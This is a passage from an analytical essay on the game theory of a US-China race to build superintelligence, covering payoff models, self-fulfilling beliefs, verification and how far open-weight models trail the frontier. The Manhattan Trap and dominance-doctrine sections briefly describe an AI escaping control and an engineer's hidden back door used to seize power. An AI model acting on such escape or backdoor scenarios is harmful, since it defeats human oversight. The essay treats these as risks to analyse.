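| It builds and the rival does not | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It holds back and the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of doom is 5% and a stag hunt when it is 20%. It switches where the expected value of building alone is 0, which happens at a probability of *w*/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is the gain from winning and *d* is the harm from doom. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's threshold of 50% is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

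The payoff for losing does not appear in this formula because a country deciding whether to break a mutual pause cannot lose either way. If it keeps to the pause, nobody builds anything, and if it breaks the pause, it has no competitor. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country can lose either way, because one side still wins after a mutual pause. If two equal countries pause, each has a 50% chance of losing, which either can cut to 32% by racing instead. The worse it is to lose, the more that reduction is worth. A country can also lose either way in Abraham and colleagues' model, because one country always gets AGI and the other gets B.

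Whether W affects an agreement's stability depends on what the agreement is for. A permanent, reliable ban would remove the fear of losing, at least while both sides kept to it. But the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for a prohibition only until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and the public supports going ahead. A government that agreed to this would still have to consider who would win after the prohibition ended.

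Even under a permanent ban, the loser's payoff affects how much trust each side needs. In the 20% column, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will too. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, that figure would rise to 71%. Believing that the winner takes all can therefore undermine a ban that both sides would prefer to keep.

One reader of the post objected to the ratio between winning and doom, arguing that a person who builds superintelligence quickly might avoid dying of old age, so for an individual leader winning could be almost as good as doom would be bad. The author replied that government officials probably don't think about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might. If they did, and considered winning as important as avoiding doom, the threshold would return to 50%.

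A positive-sum view of AI doesn't always favour restraint. The post notes that if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, and the chance of doom is very low, both sides prefer a race to a pause. Suppose losing is worth only −0.5 and the chance of doom is 1%. Each side can then expect about 0.16 from a race and 0 from a ban. Two governments that believed this would both want to build, so they would face no dilemma.

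In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), the researcher Katja Grace makes a related argument without assuming that a rival can be trusted. She doubts that AI is clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a country that cares only about itself.

### Racing while knowing the danger

In most of these models, a worse catastrophe gives rivals more reason to hold back. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first circulated in December 2025), the finance scholar David Tan argues that rational rivals can go ahead with a deployment they expect to leave them worse off, and that making the catastrophe worse will not stop them.

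Each of two countries can be the first to deploy AGI or can let the other do so. AGI has a value V, deploying it costs I, and it is safe with probability π (pi). If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss of D. The country that doesn't deploy gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so D has no effect on whether a country prefers to lead or follow. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], but it is worth more than nothing only once V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

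For example, suppose π is 80%, D is 100, I is 8 and S is 0. Each country prefers leading to following once V is above 10, but expects to gain from deployment only once V is above 35. If V is 30, the leader expects −4 and the follower −20, so both would rather lead, even though the leader expects to end up worse off than now. If D rises to 500, each country still prefers leading once V is above 10, but expects to gain only once V is above 135, so the suicide region widens from 25 units to 125.

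This comparison leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys and both get 0, as Nicholson's railway memo did. If we add it, the game becomes a stag hunt. A country that expects its rival to hold back compares 0 with −4 and holds back too, while a country that expects its rival to deploy would rather try to deploy first than accept −20. What Tan calls the suicide region is the range of values in which two countries that could both abstain would be in a stag hunt. It grows with D for the same reason that a higher *c* makes restraint possible in the RAND model.

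Tan explains the disagreement similarly. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have not yet begun to race and can still choose to cooperate, while Tan's model describes countries already racing, each of which assumes the other will accelerate. The models also differ in what a country achieves by holding back alone.

| Model | What happens if both hold back | Does holding back alone reduce the danger? | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
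|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | One country still gets AGI, with less risk | No | Can make mutual restraint stable |
| Roussel and colleagues | One country still wins, safely | Yes, because it may still win | Can make mutual restraint stable, and eventually restraint by one country alone |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nobody builds superintelligence | No | Can make mutual restraint stable |
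| Tan | Not an option | No | None, if both countries are equally safe |

Tan's assumption fits a late stage, when two governments have nearly finished systems and each expects the other to deploy any day. It fits less well while both are years from deployment and have time to negotiate. Tan himself thinks that if monitoring showed a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could stop worrying about being overtaken and prioritize safety.

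Supporters of an agreement therefore have to show that mutual restraint is feasible as well as desirable. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for the United States and China if each can expect it of the other. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can limit how companies develop and deploy such systems in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

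Verification can also make a race more dangerous. Cooperation in a stag hunt requires each side to know whether the other is keeping its promise, but an inspection that shows this will often also reveal how capable the rival is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it is usually dangerous for teams to know that. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race but destabilise the end, when a country that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system.

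To remedy this, he proposes sharing the prize. In the example above, if the follower received about 42% of the value of a safe AGI, neither country would want to deploy first until V reached 60, which is also when deployment would benefit the two countries combined. If the shares were equal, neither would ever deploy merely to avoid coming second. Tan and his opponents disagree about whether fear of catastrophe can slow a race, but they agree that rivals have less reason to rush if the runner-up can expect to do well.

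Fear of catastrophe can speed up a race if each country thinks its own engineers are more careful. Suppose a country believes that its AGI would have an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 70% chance. If the loss from a catastrophe, D, is 100, letting the rival go first adds 10 to the expected loss, which is more than the 8 it costs to deploy. The country would deploy even if AGI had no economic value. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium, and it grows with D.

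The two views predict different responses to a serious AI accident that stops short of catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an accident that made both governments raise their estimates of C would bring them closer to a pause. Tan expects an accident to change little unless it leads to new rules on liability or on sharing the prize. If each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, Tan expects the accident to speed up the race. A slowdown after an accident would be evidence against Tan's view only if those rules and beliefs about the prize had stayed the same.

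## How a belief in a race can produce the race

In a stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so what two countries expect of each other can decide which of them happens. The sociologist Merton (1948) named this kind of process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his main example, an invented bank in 1932 is solvent, but enough depositors believe a rumour that it isn't, and they ruin it by withdrawing their money.

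Merton also described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each sees the other's moves as offensive and responds with moves it considers defensive. Both build up their stockpiles, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. People who predicted the war can then cite it as proof that they were right.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes two changes to this definition. First, some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this is the reason, so he doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Second, the belief can be arbitrary instead of false. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, what matters is whether it would have gone home if the police had held back, and it may make no sense to ask whether it was "really" peaceful. Similarly, when a government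 tries to predict whether its rival will race, its own behaviour may decide the answer.

Predictions can also prevent what they predict. Merton called these "suicidal prophecies". A forecast that an AI race will end in catastrophe would be one if it frightened both governments into stopping.

### How suspicion grows

In Jervis's account of the stag hunt, a hunter can do harm just by voicing a suspicion. If he says he doubts the others, they have more reason to fear that he will leave, which makes them more likely to leave and his doubts more reasonable. Calling AI a race could have this effect before anyone changes a budget or a law.

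Suspicion grows faster when leaders assume that everyone can see their good intentions. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear it. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviets were planning aggression. An American official who regards an AI lead as purely defensive could similarly misread a Chinese programme as evidence of aggressive intent.

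Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed the United States was secure enough to wait, while its supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, like those supporters, think waiting is too dangerous.

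A belief in a race can cause a race in two ways. It can determine which of two stable outcomes happens without changing the payoffs, or it can lead governments to act in ways that change the payoffs.

### How much confidence a pause requires

We can calculate how confident a country must be that its rival will pause by using the game in which both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. Let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses and *p* the chance of doom if anyone builds it. Winning is worth V, losing L, and doom −D.

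If the rival builds, the chance of doom is *p* whatever the country does. Building then raises its chance of being the winner from zero to one-half, which is worth (1 − *p*)(V − L)/2. If the rival pauses, a country that builds alone gives up a payoff of 0 for one of (1 − *p*)V − *p*D, so it loses *p*D − (1 − *p*)V. Weighting these two amounts by their probabilities shows that pausing is the better choice when

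*q*/(1 − *q*) ≥ [(1 − *p*)(V − L)/2] / [*p*D − (1 − *p*)V]

The table gives the lowest *q* that satisfies this when V is 1 and D is 9.

| Value of losing (L) | 12% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom | 30% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 81% | 44% | 26% |
| 0 | 69% | 29% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 17% | 8% |

In the model, a pause requires less trust if a country expects the benefits to be shared. At a 20% chance of doom, the country needs 44% confidence if it expects the runner-up to lose as much as the winner gains, but 17% if it expects the runner-up to get half as much as the winner. Nobody has measured what any government thinks these quantities are, so this is not a finding about governments.

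With the same numbers, a belief in a race could produce one. Suppose the United States and China both see a 20% chance of doom, both think L is 0.5, and each is 40% confident that the other will pause, so both pause. American officials then come to believe that the winner takes all and that L is −1. They now need to be 44% confident that China will pause, and they are only 40% confident, so they start to build. China sees this, stops expecting the United States to pause, and starts to build too. American officials can then cite the Chinese programme as proof that China was always going to race, although China would have kept to the pause if the United States had.

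Deposit insurance also discourages bank runs by raising L, because an insured depositor loses nothing by being last in the queue. Biggs cites an estimate that in the 1920s, when only some American states insured deposits, insurance halved the number of banks that had to suspend withdrawals because of runs. Jervis gives a similar example from Rhodesia, where there was a proposal to guarantee departing whites fair payment for their property. The guarantee might have made whites more willing to stay, because each could have safely waited to see whether the others left.

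### How a small fear spreads

A country can end up in a race even if everyone trusts it. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), a survey of models of conflict, shows that mistrust on one side is enough to start one. Suppose everyone knows that country A is peaceful, but A thinks country B is probably an aggressor. A will arm out of fear. B knows this, so it will arm as well, even if it would have preferred peace.

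Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that a much smaller fear can have the same result. In their model, each country knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. There is a small chance that a country's cost is so low that it will arm whatever its rival does. Under some conditions, this small chance makes an arms race certain.

In an invented example, each country's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Arming against an unarmed rival brings a gain of 0.4, and being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 10. Only countries with costs below 0.4 will arm regardless of what they expect their rival to do, and the chance of facing one is 5%. Given that chance, any country with a cost below 0.88 will also arm, since staying unarmed would mean an expected loss of 0.5 and a missed expected gain of 0.38. The chance that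 a country arms is now 11%, so countries with costs up to about 1.5 arm too, which raises the chance to 18%. After six more rounds of this reasoning, the chance reaches 100%, and even a country whose cost of arming is 20 times the possible gain will arm.

If the loss from being caught unarmed were 6 instead of 10, the process would stop at about 17%. Fear therefore spreads further when people expect that coming second would be ruinous, as those with a winner-take-all view of AI often do.

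Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking can prevent this, even when the messages are non-binding and carry no penalty. If the chance of facing a country that will arm regardless is small enough, the game with talk has an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. In that equilibrium, countries that are fairly inclined to arm say so. This keeps fear from spreading to the remaining countries, which no longer have to worry that a rival who promises peace is one of these.

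### Reassurance and its price

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how a state can earn trust when its rival starts out too suspicious to cooperate. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe his reassurance game, two states play a stag hunt twice, and each may be a normal state or an aggressor that never cooperates. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 to a normal state, mutual conflict 0, exploiting the other side 0.5 and being exploited −1. If they play only once, a normal state should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other is an aggressor is at most one-third. If they play twice, it can cooperate in the first round even if it thinks that chance is as high as 60%.

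The second round matters because a state can learn about its rival by showing restraint in the first. If the rival also holds back, both can expect peace in the second round. A state that starts with hostility looks like an aggressor, so it gets conflict in the second round whoever its rival is.

An aggressor might pretend to be peaceful in the first round to gain more in the second. Kydd therefore emphasized costly signals, which are gestures that a peaceful state is willing to make but that an aggressor would lose too much by imitating. Letting foreign inspectors into a large data centre would be more convincing than a speech, because a government planning a secret sprint would have more to lose from the inspection.

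Holding back first can also help, if the rival interprets the move correctly. With the same payoffs, a state that openly holds back and expects a normal rival to copy it can accept up to a 50% chance that the rival is an aggressor, rather than one-third. A 10% chance that the rival will mistake restraint for hostility lowers that limit to 44%. Once the chance of a mistake is above 25%, going first is no better than both sides choosing at once. A pause in AI development would therefore do little to reassure rivals who could not observe it.

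Jervis suggested splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side risks much before seeing whether the other has cooperated. This would suit an agreement on safety testing or on the size of training runs. It would be less useful at the end of a race, if a single breach could bring a decisive lead.

### Why spirals end, and why that may not help

Suppose one country makes a peaceful move and the other mistakes it for a hostile one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if both know about the mistake, two normal countries will eventually settle into peace, because the first understands why the second reacted badly and keeps trying. If the first doesn't know, a single early mistake can trap them in permanent conflict. The second country retaliates for a hostile act that never happened, the first sees an unprovoked attack, and each then has good reason to distrust the other. The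 same survey mentions Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which most Americans thought was consistent with existing policy and China saw as a significant escalation.

Yet most spirals of distrust end. Northern Ireland had a ceasefire in 1994 and a peace agreement in 1998, and hardliners helped negotiate Colombia's power-sharing agreement of 1957. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Cycles of Conflict* (2014) explains this with a model in which each generation knows how the other side last behaved but not how the conflict began.

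Suppose each group starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the other is incurably aggressive, and a peaceful act looks hostile 5% of the time. A group that sees a hostile act in the first round raises its estimate to 83% and turns hostile. By the seventh round, there have been seven chances for a mistake to start a conflict, so being in one is weaker evidence that the other group is aggressive. The estimate is then 45%, which is just low enough, given the payoffs above, for a group to try peace again.

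If mistakes happen only 1% of the time, a hostile act is stronger evidence of aggression, and the groups wait until the thirtieth round. Fewer spirals begin, but they last longer. Two peaceful groups would be hostile in about 13% of rounds, compared with 14% when mistakes happen 5% of the time. Kydd expected tragic spirals between states that want only security to be a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improves. His result came from a game played once, and in this repeated version better information hardly reduces the time spent in conflict.

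The model is of limited comfort about AI because peace returns only when people forget how the conflict started. If they remember everything they saw but don't know what the other side saw, they stay trapped in conflict permanently. Two governments with archives and intelligence services are closer to this second case. Even if mistrust between the United States and China would eventually fade, one of them might build superintelligence before it does.

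### When acting on the belief changes the payoffs

So far, the belief has changed what countries do but not what each outcome is worth to them. Biggs uses the term "reactive conflict" for cases in which acting on a belief gives the other side new reasons to behave as expected. For example, when police attack a crowd because they believe it is a violent mob, the crowd fights back because it has been attacked, whether or not it accepts the police's view of it.

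A government that expects the winner of an AI race to take everything might keep its research secret, stop selling chips or model access to its rival, and cut other trade. Each step reduces what the runner-up can get. If these measures lowered L from 0.5 to −1, the confidence needed for a pause at a 20% chance of doom would rise from 17% to 44%. The policies would have made the prediction that the winner keeps the gains more accurate, without any change in the technology. American export controls on advanced chips may be a real example.

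Cutting trade can also remove a reason to keep an agreement. At a 5% chance of doom, building alone is worth 0.5 in the same model and a mutual pause is worth 0, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country also gains 0.6 from trade with the other, which it would lose by breaking the pause. Keeping the pause is then worth more than breaking it, and the game is a stag hunt. If the countries have already stopped trading, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and reassurance alone would not be enough. They would have to restore the trade or find some other benefit that depends on restraint.

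Jervis describes in *Psychology and Security* how Japanese leaders in the 1930s wanted economic self-sufficiency because they expected a war with the West. This required control of raw materials in China and Southeast Asia, which Britain and the United States were unwilling to allow. Japan's search for security therefore deepened the conflict it feared. But Jervis doubts that better diplomacy would have prevented the conflict, since he finds it hard to think of any way the West could have made Japan feel secure.

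### When the belief makes no difference

In a true prisoner's dilemma played once, reassuring a country about its rival does not change its best choice, which is to race whatever the rival does. Its beliefs about the payoffs still matter, because they determine whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Its beliefs about the rival also matter if the game is repeated indefinitely, because its restraint now may lead the rival to show restraint later.

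A rival may also be hostile for reasons other than fear. Jervis thinks Soviet leaders would have tried to expand their influence for as long as they saw opportunities and the United States remained capitalist, so a more conciliatory American policy would have brought only a temporary thaw. He warns that leaders can miss real aggression as well as imagine it. British leaders blamed the First World War on misunderstanding, which made them too ready to believe that Hitler had only limited grievances.

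Governments always justify arms programmes as a response to a foreign threat, but Jervis points out that the real cause may be domestic politics or the economy. Similarly, if a country's AI companies would spend just as much without a foreign competitor, its beliefs about China or America are not the reason it is racing.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating on the racers' own assumptions. They say racers assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and have reason to attack its data centres before it succeeded.

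The paper considers three ways the United States could avoid this danger and finds problems with each. Rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The United States might keep the project secret, but energy use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety. Espionage is a further problem, because rivals could keep up by stealing the system and would have more reason to attack if they couldn't steal it.

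Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely. To get so far ahead of every army and every other AI, a system would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop new ways to control it. A system that could defeat any army would also be more dangerous if it escaped. If its makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies.

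An advocate of racing can reply that this is a case for an agreement, not for one country to stop alone. In Katzke and Futerman's example of a 10% and a 20% risk, American leaders build because they fear that China will if they don't. Katzke and Futerman answer that each side can come to trust the other's restraint, and that imperfect verification would be enough because mutual restraint is worth so much more than a race.

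They also discuss one reason arms control treaties are rare, which is that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may reveal military secrets. They think this is less of a problem for superintelligence, because building it would need huge data centres that satellites can see and that would be distinct from most civilian AI. But they concede this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing power.

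The argument also depends on leaders accepting how dangerous the race is. A leader who believes the winner would gain a decisive advantage but puts the chance of disaster at 5% may still face a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability of losing control, so such a leader could accept much of their reasoning and still race.

### What would show that the belief was self-fulfilling

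Anyone who claims that belief in an AI race caused the race has to show that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. A race that follows talk of a race is weak evidence of this, because accurate warnings also come before the events they predict. The next table shows what to expect under each explanation if one country speeds up because it believes its rival is racing.

| Evidence about the rival | The belief caused the race | The rival was in a prisoner's dilemma | Domestic pressures drove the rival |
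|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first country speeds up | No racing programme, or plans that depend on what others do | Already racing or preparing to | Growth that follows its own budgets and politics |
| After the first country speeds up | Speeds up in response | Races as it would have anyway | Little change |
| After convincing proof that the first country will hold back | Slows down | Keeps racing and takes advantage | Little change |

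Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This fits the first column, but it concerns only the first row. To fill in the second row, researchers would need Chinese decisions that followed particular American actions, and records showing that officials made those decisions because of those actions. Public statements would not be enough, since a government can blame its rival for a programme it wanted anyway.

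The third row is the most informative, and Merton used a similar test in his study of racial prejudice. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Merton argued that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking by leaving Black workers few other jobs, and he pointed out that strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions admitted them. An equivalent test for AI would require a government to drop its assumption of a race, give its rival real evidence of this and watch how the rival responded. If the rival slowed down while the technology and the prize stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the belief had kept the race going.

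The history of bank runs is a reason to demand such evidence. Biggs reports that runs could force solvent banks to suspend withdrawals, but that historians have found little evidence that runs often destroyed them. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, the banks that failed were already weaker than those that survived.

As a further check, Biggs proposes asking whether the outcome would change if the people involved understood how their own actions had helped cause it. For an AI race, that would mean officials in both countries accepting that the other side had sped up out of fear. If they accepted this, could reliably verify restraint and still chose to race, something other than a mistaken belief about the rival would be driving them.

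## How far the first developer really keeps the gains

People who expect the first developer of very powerful AI to keep nearly all the gains may have good reason, as did depositors who distrusted Chicago's weaker banks in 1932. If so, a government would be foolish to drop that belief just because doing so would make a pause easier. Nobody can measure the winner's advantage, W, because the technology doesn't exist yet, but there are arguments about what a lead would be worth and plenty of data on how long leads last now.

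### How a small lead could become total

In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine and reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Two of them work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so this is an account by critics. The argument has four steps:

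1. AI systems become able to do most or all AI research. Progress then depends on how good these systems are, and no longer on how many talented people a company employs. Shortages of chips or energy could slow it, but AI might ease them by designing better chips.
2. The developer with the best AI researchers improves them fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing.
3. The leader uses its AI to develop and mass-produce weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating.
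4. It disarms its rivals cheaply, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes so that nobody can catch up.

Each step depends on the one before. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the chance of the whole sequence at 41%. The outcome is far from certain, but no government would ignore a chance that high of permanent domination.

Some evidence supports the first step. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But this evidence does little to support the later steps, because progress could speed up for everyone without giving one developer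 a lead.

The first country to build a superintelligence might not keep the gains either. Katzke and Futerman fear what the few people in charge of it could do to their fellow citizens, and Amadori and colleagues add that an engineer who had hidden a back door in the system could also seize power.

### How big a lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask how large a lead in AI would have to be to be decisive. Advocates of racing seem to imagine that AI will reach a point where it can defeat anyone one generation behind. A decisive advantage may instead require a much larger gap, such as 15 generations. An army with the AI of 2040 might crush one with today's AI, yet have no such advantage over one with AI from 2039.

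They give several reasons why a large gap would be hard to open. Extra computing power and data seem to bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. States can also steal models. Observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level would withstand the best-resourced states. Reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A state that feared defeat could also sabotage or attack its rival's data centres, as Katzke and Futerman also warn.

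Theft and sabotage limit the winner's advantage mainly between states, since a company can't physically attack a competitor. They also give little reason for optimism, because a country that keeps up by attacking its rival's data centres reduces that advantage without making the contest less hostile.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider any of this conclusive. AI might help companies secure their models, or find more efficient training methods so quickly that the leader extends its lead despite diminishing returns. Still, they think the gains from winning are less certain than racers assume. They therefore lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

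This change is too small to do much. A country that races still gets 3 if its rival holds back, the same as if both held back, and it gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. It therefore never does worse by racing, and should race if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back. If the payoff of racing alone fell to 2, the game would be a stag hunt, and a country should hold back if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. Scepticism about a decisive strategic advantage therefore has to go further than this, or be combined with a greater fear of catastrophe, to change what a wary government should do.

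### Invention and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts for a different reason that the first developer keeps the gains. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, change the balance of power by spreading across an economy. This takes decades because firms have to reorganize and large numbers of ordinary engineers have to learn new skills. The country that spreads the technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but in Ding's account the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine-based manufacturing through many industries.

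Ding and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to war in 2023. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that any country will quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI can build them.

If Ding is right, W is low for inventing advanced AI, but a country that adopts it slowly could still fall far behind. His theory is about how great powers overtake each other, so a government that cares about relative gains still has plenty to worry about. But the theory does not include a point at which one country wins the contest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race, and a country that loses a year in the spread of a technology can make it up later.

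One objection to Ding's argument is that people had to learn how to use earlier technologies, whereas an AI that matched people at most mental work could do the engineers' work itself. Factories, power stations and procurement would still take time, so the delay might shrink without disappearing. Ding's argument depends more on how much the delay shrinks than on who reaches AGI first.

### How many months the followers trail

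The usual way to measure a lead is to find how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index of general ability, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before that date.

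The research group Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its own index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in five fields, from mathematics to cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover cyber skills alone.

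| Follower | Period | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Chinese) | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 6 | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, average | Early 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, average | Since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
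| GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open-weight), cyber | 2026 | 6 to 7 | Barry |

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. CAISI included two tests whose questions are not public, so developers could not have trained on them. The date of measurement also matters, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind a month later.

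Some people describe the same contest as a tie. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. It also found that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025. On Epoch AI's index, however, every leading model since 2023 had been American. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work when everyone is improving quickly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in October the Chinese model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index.

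Leads among American companies are shorter still. In spring 2026 the best standard models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the three-point gap is less than three months of progress. None of these companies could count on staying ahead for long. From Beijing, however, they may look like a single leader that has stayed ahead for years.

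A lead of a few months can also be worth much more to a state than to a company. A company whose coding assistant is four months ahead of a rival's gains four months of extra sales. An intelligence agency with the only AI good at finding software flaws could break into foreign networks during those months and stay in them afterward. AISI regards the same interval as time for defenders to prepare.

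### Learning from the leader's answers

One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. How much of the gap it closes is hard to estimate because developers rarely disclose where their training data came from. The uneven abilities of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, give some indication.

When the model appeared in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best in a test of building websites and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it lagged behind the best models at attacking software. In tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

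The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible because the public versions of the American models have safeguards that the testers switched off. A company training its model on the public versions' answers would see few about how to attack software. But American developers may also have put more effort into cyber skills. In April, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in these skills it had seen, which left followers little time to respond.

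Distillation keeps W low only while the leader sells access to its best model. A company usually has to sell access because it needs the revenue. A government that valued its lead more than the revenue could order the company to stop, and then foreign rivals would have nothing to copy. A follower also can't overtake the leader by copying alone.

### Who has the computing power

The gap in computing power is far wider than the gap in models. One of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, up from 19,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that the site had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

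Chip production is more lopsided. AI chips need special fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two figures suggests that Nvidia will produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and still about 100 times as much in 2028.

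Followers have nearly matched leading models with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about one-eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released five months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. The estimate of GPT-5's computing power is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Moonshot would still have used much less.

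So far, a large advantage in computing power has produced only a short lead in what models can do. That advantage could matter more once a country wants to run millions of AI workers at once, for research or military planning. American companies can all buy from Nvidia, so chips give them less of an advantage over one another than over Chinese companies.

Part of the gap between the countries also results from policy choices. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article in favour of export controls estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

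### Who makes the money

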